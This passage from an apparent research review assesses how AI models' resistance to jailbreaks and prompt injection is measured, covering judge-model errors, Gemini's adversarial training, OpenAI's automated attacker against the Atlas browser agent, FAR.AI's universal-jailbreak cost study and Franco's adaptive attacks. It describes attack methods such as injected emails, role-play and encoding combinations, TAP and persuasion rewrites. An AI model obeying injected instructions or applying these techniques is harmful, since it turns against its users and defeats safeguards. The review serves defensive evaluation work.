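| A plain yes-or-no question | 6% | 10% | 88% |
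| A detailed scoring guide (StrongREJECT) | 50% | 22% | 50% |
| Semantic reconstruction | 48% | 36% | 42% |

The range from 6% to 88% reflects more than differences in scoring. The judge model also guided the attack as it ran, so each column comes from a separate run, and a poor judge could have weakened the attack. But the same thing would happen in many real evaluations.

Davis and colleagues propose a method called semantic reconstruction. A language model sees only the response and writes the request that its content would answer. The method then generates five decoys, which are similar requests for something slightly different. For each decoy, the model decides whether the decoy or the reconstructed request matches the original, if either does. The attack counts as successful if the model picks the reconstruction in most of the comparisons.

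In one example, someone asks for an advertisement encouraging children to eat laundry detergent, and the model warns parents about the danger instead. A simple check for standard refusal phrases finds none and reports a successful jailbreak. A request reconstructed from the model's response would be for safety advice, which doesn't match the original request.

On human-labelled responses from HarmBench, the method's average error was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the plain question and 0.41 for the scoring guide. It almost never mistook a refusal for a success. But on another collection, its average error for responses that fulfilled the harmful request was 0.43 when they were substantive and 0.52 when they were incomplete. Many of these responses contained too little detail for the model to work out what the person had asked.

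Davis and colleagues call their method conservative because it avoids overstating how well an attack works. But when a developer wants to show that a model is robust, undercounting successful attacks makes the model look safer than it is. If the judge misses 40% of real successes and makes no other mistakes, a true success rate of 10% appears as 6%. Davis and colleagues warn against using their method alone to certify that a model is safe. Such a developer would do better with a judge that flags too many responses, followed by human review of the flagged ones.

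## Evidence from deployed systems

Outsiders can learn how a deployed AI system responds to attacks by testing it themselves, entering prize competitions to break it, or reading about incidents, but they rarely see its training losses. Commercial systems often have filters that screen requests and responses, so an attack may fail because of a filter rather than anything the model learned in training.

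The most informative cases are those in which a company trained a model against attacks and someone then attacked it again.

### Gemini after adversarial training

Google's Gemini models can use tools that read a user's data, and some of those tools also bring in material an attacker may have written. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini to ignore instructions hidden in such material.

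After this training, the success rate of existing attacks dropped from 92% to 18%. But when the researchers ran a new adaptive attack on the trained model, it succeeded 94.6% of the time in one scenario. The 18% was therefore a poor guide to how often an attack designed for the trained model could succeed. The 94.6% is not an average over all scenarios, so it doesn't mean that training achieved nothing.

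The tests used the same attack algorithms as the training, so the fresh attack needed only a new search against the changed model. This was a fairly lenient test of the defence, because an algorithm not used in training might do even better.

Adaptive attacks on research defences had produced similar reversals, but here the target was a model people use for everyday tasks. In its summary of the work, Google DeepMind (2025) says the threat of indirect prompt injection requires constant vigilance and several layers of defence.

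### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, has an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. In October 2025, users began posting examples of successful prompt injections against it. Fortune (2025) describes one in which buttons on a web page contained hidden commands that could replace the contents of the user's clipboard with malicious links as the agent moved through the site.

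OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an automated search for prompt injections. The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. It writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before choosing a final version.

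In OpenAI's example, the attacker puts a malicious email in the user's inbox. The user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent reads the email, follows its instructions and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive.

OpenAI trained new versions of the agent against its best automated attacker, focusing on attacks that still worked, and released one of them to all Atlas users. It also strengthened the safeguards around the model, and it uses successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the model's context. A later drop in successful attacks therefore could not be attributed to training alone.

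The automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign (people attacking the system to test it) or in external reports. This is good evidence that the earlier tests had missed real weaknesses. But the finding reveals little about how robust the updated agent is, because OpenAI published no attack success rates or training losses from before or after the update.

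An attacker inside the company can see reasoning that OpenAI hides from users, so if it searched hard and found no working attack, that would be stronger evidence of robustness than a failed search by an equally capable outsider. OpenAI doesn't report such a result. It writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. Brave, which makes a competing browser, has warned in its research that all AI-powered browsers, not just Atlas, are vulnerable to such attacks (Fortune, 2025).

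### Filters added to trained models

For the most dangerous kinds of misuse, companies have added further layers of protection. In May 2025, Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4 with Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI introduced a multilayered defence with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding monitors that read a model's internal activations, and cites Constitutional Classifiers++, Anthropic's 2026 successor to its earlier filters, as an example. Such monitors can be harder to fool than text filters, because disguising a request may change its wording without changing how the model represents the answer.

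The first systems with these layers were not secure. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and publishes the leaderboard, found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of Opus 4 and GPT-5, including the safeguards meant to prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. FAR.AI also worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to reduce the risks, according to its newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025).

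In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes his team's two years of testing safeguards with most of the leading developers. The team looked for universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can reuse to get accurate harmful information over the many exchanges that a serious project requires. Every model the talk covers could be jailbroken, but finding a jailbreak had become much harder.

Davies attributes this improvement to dedicated engineering, not greater intelligence. Scores on capability tests account for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). A developer therefore can't expect a model to become robust merely by becoming more capable. The comparison doesn't separate adversarial training from the other engineering, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

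### What a universal jailbreak costs to find

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a comparison of models from four companies under the same attacks. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, including role-play, appeals to false authority and ways of encoding text. Combining them gives more than 100 million possible jailbreaks. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

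A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, or cyber threats. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per area. Those that worked on at least half went on to another 24 requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to the full set of 72.

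| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

About one random combination in 16 was universal for Grok and one in 56 for Gemini. The expert did far better, mainly by using effective techniques more often, and 77% of the expert's combinations succeeded against Grok. Both methods had the most success in the same areas, so the expert seems to have exploited known weaknesses more efficiently without finding a different kind.

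Progress in one area didn't carry over to the others. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats against Grok 4.3 and none against the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, about as many universal jailbreaks or more worked against Grok 4.5.

The cost of finding a jailbreak depends heavily on how it is calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives an average cost of $24 for a cyber jailbreak on Grok, which is the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The full study also estimates the cost to an attacker who stops after finding one jailbreak. That estimate, which corrects for near-copies of the same idea, is $206. It moves cyber from Grok's cheapest area to the most expensive of the four areas in which Grok failed.

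The announcement's claim that the $58 attack worked in every area tested is also too strong, because neither search found a universal jailbreak for biological threats on Grok 4.5.

The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound, not what anyone paid to break the two stronger models. When all 1,000 random combinations fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of them work. An attacker drawing from the same collection would then need more than 330 tries on average. Multiplying this by the cost of testing each combination gives the bound.

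The $14,200 bound looks too high for an attacker who first tries each combination on eight requests and runs the full test of 103 only if that trial goes well. Such trials made Grok and Gemini roughly 5 to 11 times cheaper to break, yet Timm and colleagues give the same bound with or without them. If nearly every combination failed its trial, their formula would put the bound closer to $1,100. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would still rank as the most robust, but by a much smaller margin.

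Errors by the judge models also affect the counts. On responses that people had labelled, the judges missed 23.6% of real successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would appear to work on about 73%, just below the threshold for a universal jailbreak. Grok and Gemini therefore probably had more universal jailbreaks than the study counted. The miss rate for the two stronger models is unknown, because the 200 labelled responses from earlier Claude and GPT models contained no successful attacks.

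The largest limitation is that every attack was fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that search for a jailbreak by repeatedly querying the target, because of their cost, and they note that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had withstood all 1,500 combinations, to help with cyberattacks. A model can resist one collection of attacks and still fail against an attack outside it.

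FAR.AI's result therefore supports a claim about the cost of one method in July 2026. Finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by drawing fixed combinations from this collection cost much more than finding one for the other two models. The higher cost is useful because an attacker with little money or skill may give up or turn to a weaker model. But an attacker with a better method could spend far less, much as a suffix search and a set of ready-made templates require very different amounts of computation to break the same model.

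### Refusing more often and being harder to break

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used both adaptive and fixed attacks on three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1. The study covers 7,826 harmful requests on subjects ranging from misinformation to malware. Five judge models reviewed every apparent success, and Franco counted only those that at least four confirmed.

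Fixed disguises such as encodings and role-play templates succeeded in only 0.17% of 46,956 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% of the same number against Fable 5. This agrees with FAR.AI's finding that Fable 5 resists fixed attacks. But TAP, which uses the model's responses to improve its prompts, succeeded on 5.02% of requests to Fable 5, though only 0.6% of cybersecurity requests. These successes don't amount to a universal jailbreak, because each may need its own prompt.

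Franco then asked how much of the difference between the models came from some of them not answering at all. The overall success rate is a product:

$$\text{success rate} = \text{share of prompts answered} \times \text{success rate on answered prompts}$$

A prompt counts as answered here if it got any text in response, even a written refusal. The table compares TAP with a persuasion attack, which rewrites the request once and gets no feedback from the model.

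| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts answered, both attacks | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP, all prompts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| TAP, answered prompts | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, all prompts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, answered prompts | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5 looks much more robust to TAP than Opus 4.8 over all prompts, largely because it answered fewer of them. Dividing the TAP rates shows that Opus 4.8 answered about 84% of TAP's prompts and Fable 5 only about 52%. If Fable 5 had also answered 84% and failed at the same rate per answer, TAP would have succeeded on 8.2% of requests, almost the same as for Opus 4.8. Unanswered prompts explain much less of the difference under persuasion, where Fable 5 remains far more robust than the other two models even on the prompts it answered.

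Some adversarial-training losses reward a model for making refusals more likely. Such a loss can fall because the model refuses more prompts of every kind, even if it remains just as easy to break when it doesn't refuse. Refusing harmful requests still provides protection, but how much usefulness the model loses depends on how often it also refuses harmless requests, and Franco tested only harmful ones.

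The rates for answered prompts aren't a pure measure of robustness either, because each model answered a different set of prompts. A model that returns empty responses to the most dangerous requests may do well on the rest because they are easier to handle safely. An empty response could also come from a filter rather than the model, which would make it evidence about the filter.

Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three models and, by Franco's main measure, the least robust. Overall, persuasion succeeded 18 times as often against it as against its predecessor. On requests involving child safety, TAP's success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, but persuasion's rose from 0.1% to 4.6%. The combined rate barely changed, but a developer who tested child safety only with TAP would have seen a clear improvement.

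Part of this change may come from the attacker, because Franco used one Qwen model to attack Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and a newer one to attack Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success rate of both attacks about equally, and should not have lowered TAP's success rate on child safety. The attacker is therefore unlikely to explain the whole change. Retesting Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question, but Franco has not done this.

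The ranking also depends partly on the judges, who confirmed between 20.0% and 66.5% of the apparent successes. Fable 5 is the most robust model no matter how many judges have to agree, but Opus 4.8 becomes the least robust if one or two judges are enough to count a success. All the success rates are probably too low, because the panel saw only responses that an automatic scorer had already flagged.

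Franco accessed the models through their standard API, without the filters and monitoring that a finished product may add. Those safeguards could lower the success rates in ordinary use.

### Grading the jailbreaks that testers find

Counting jailbreaks gives equal weight to a trick that yields one mildly harmful answer and a method that automates cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 with the support of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a rating system to distinguish them. The Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to CVSS, the standard scale for rating software vulnerabilities. The draft covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and gives each one four scores from 0 to 3.

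| Score | A jailbreak rated 0 | A jailbreak rated 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Offers nothing beyond existing tools | Gives about the same abilities as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant guidance from an expert | Lets a novice automate an attack with little effort |
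| Ease of discovery | Takes a lot of money, special access or special infrastructure | Is available to anyone who looks it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical, and the capability gain score limits how much the others can change it. For example, a jailbreak that helps someone overload a website would score 0 for capability gain if criminals already sell that service.

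The baseline moves as other tools improve, so the same jailbreak could receive a lower rating two years later even if the model hasn't changed. The lower rating would then not reflect a change in the model's robustness. The Forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

FAR.AI's dollar figures correspond most closely to ease of discovery. They are less informative about capability gain because Timm and colleagues checked whether responses were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate.
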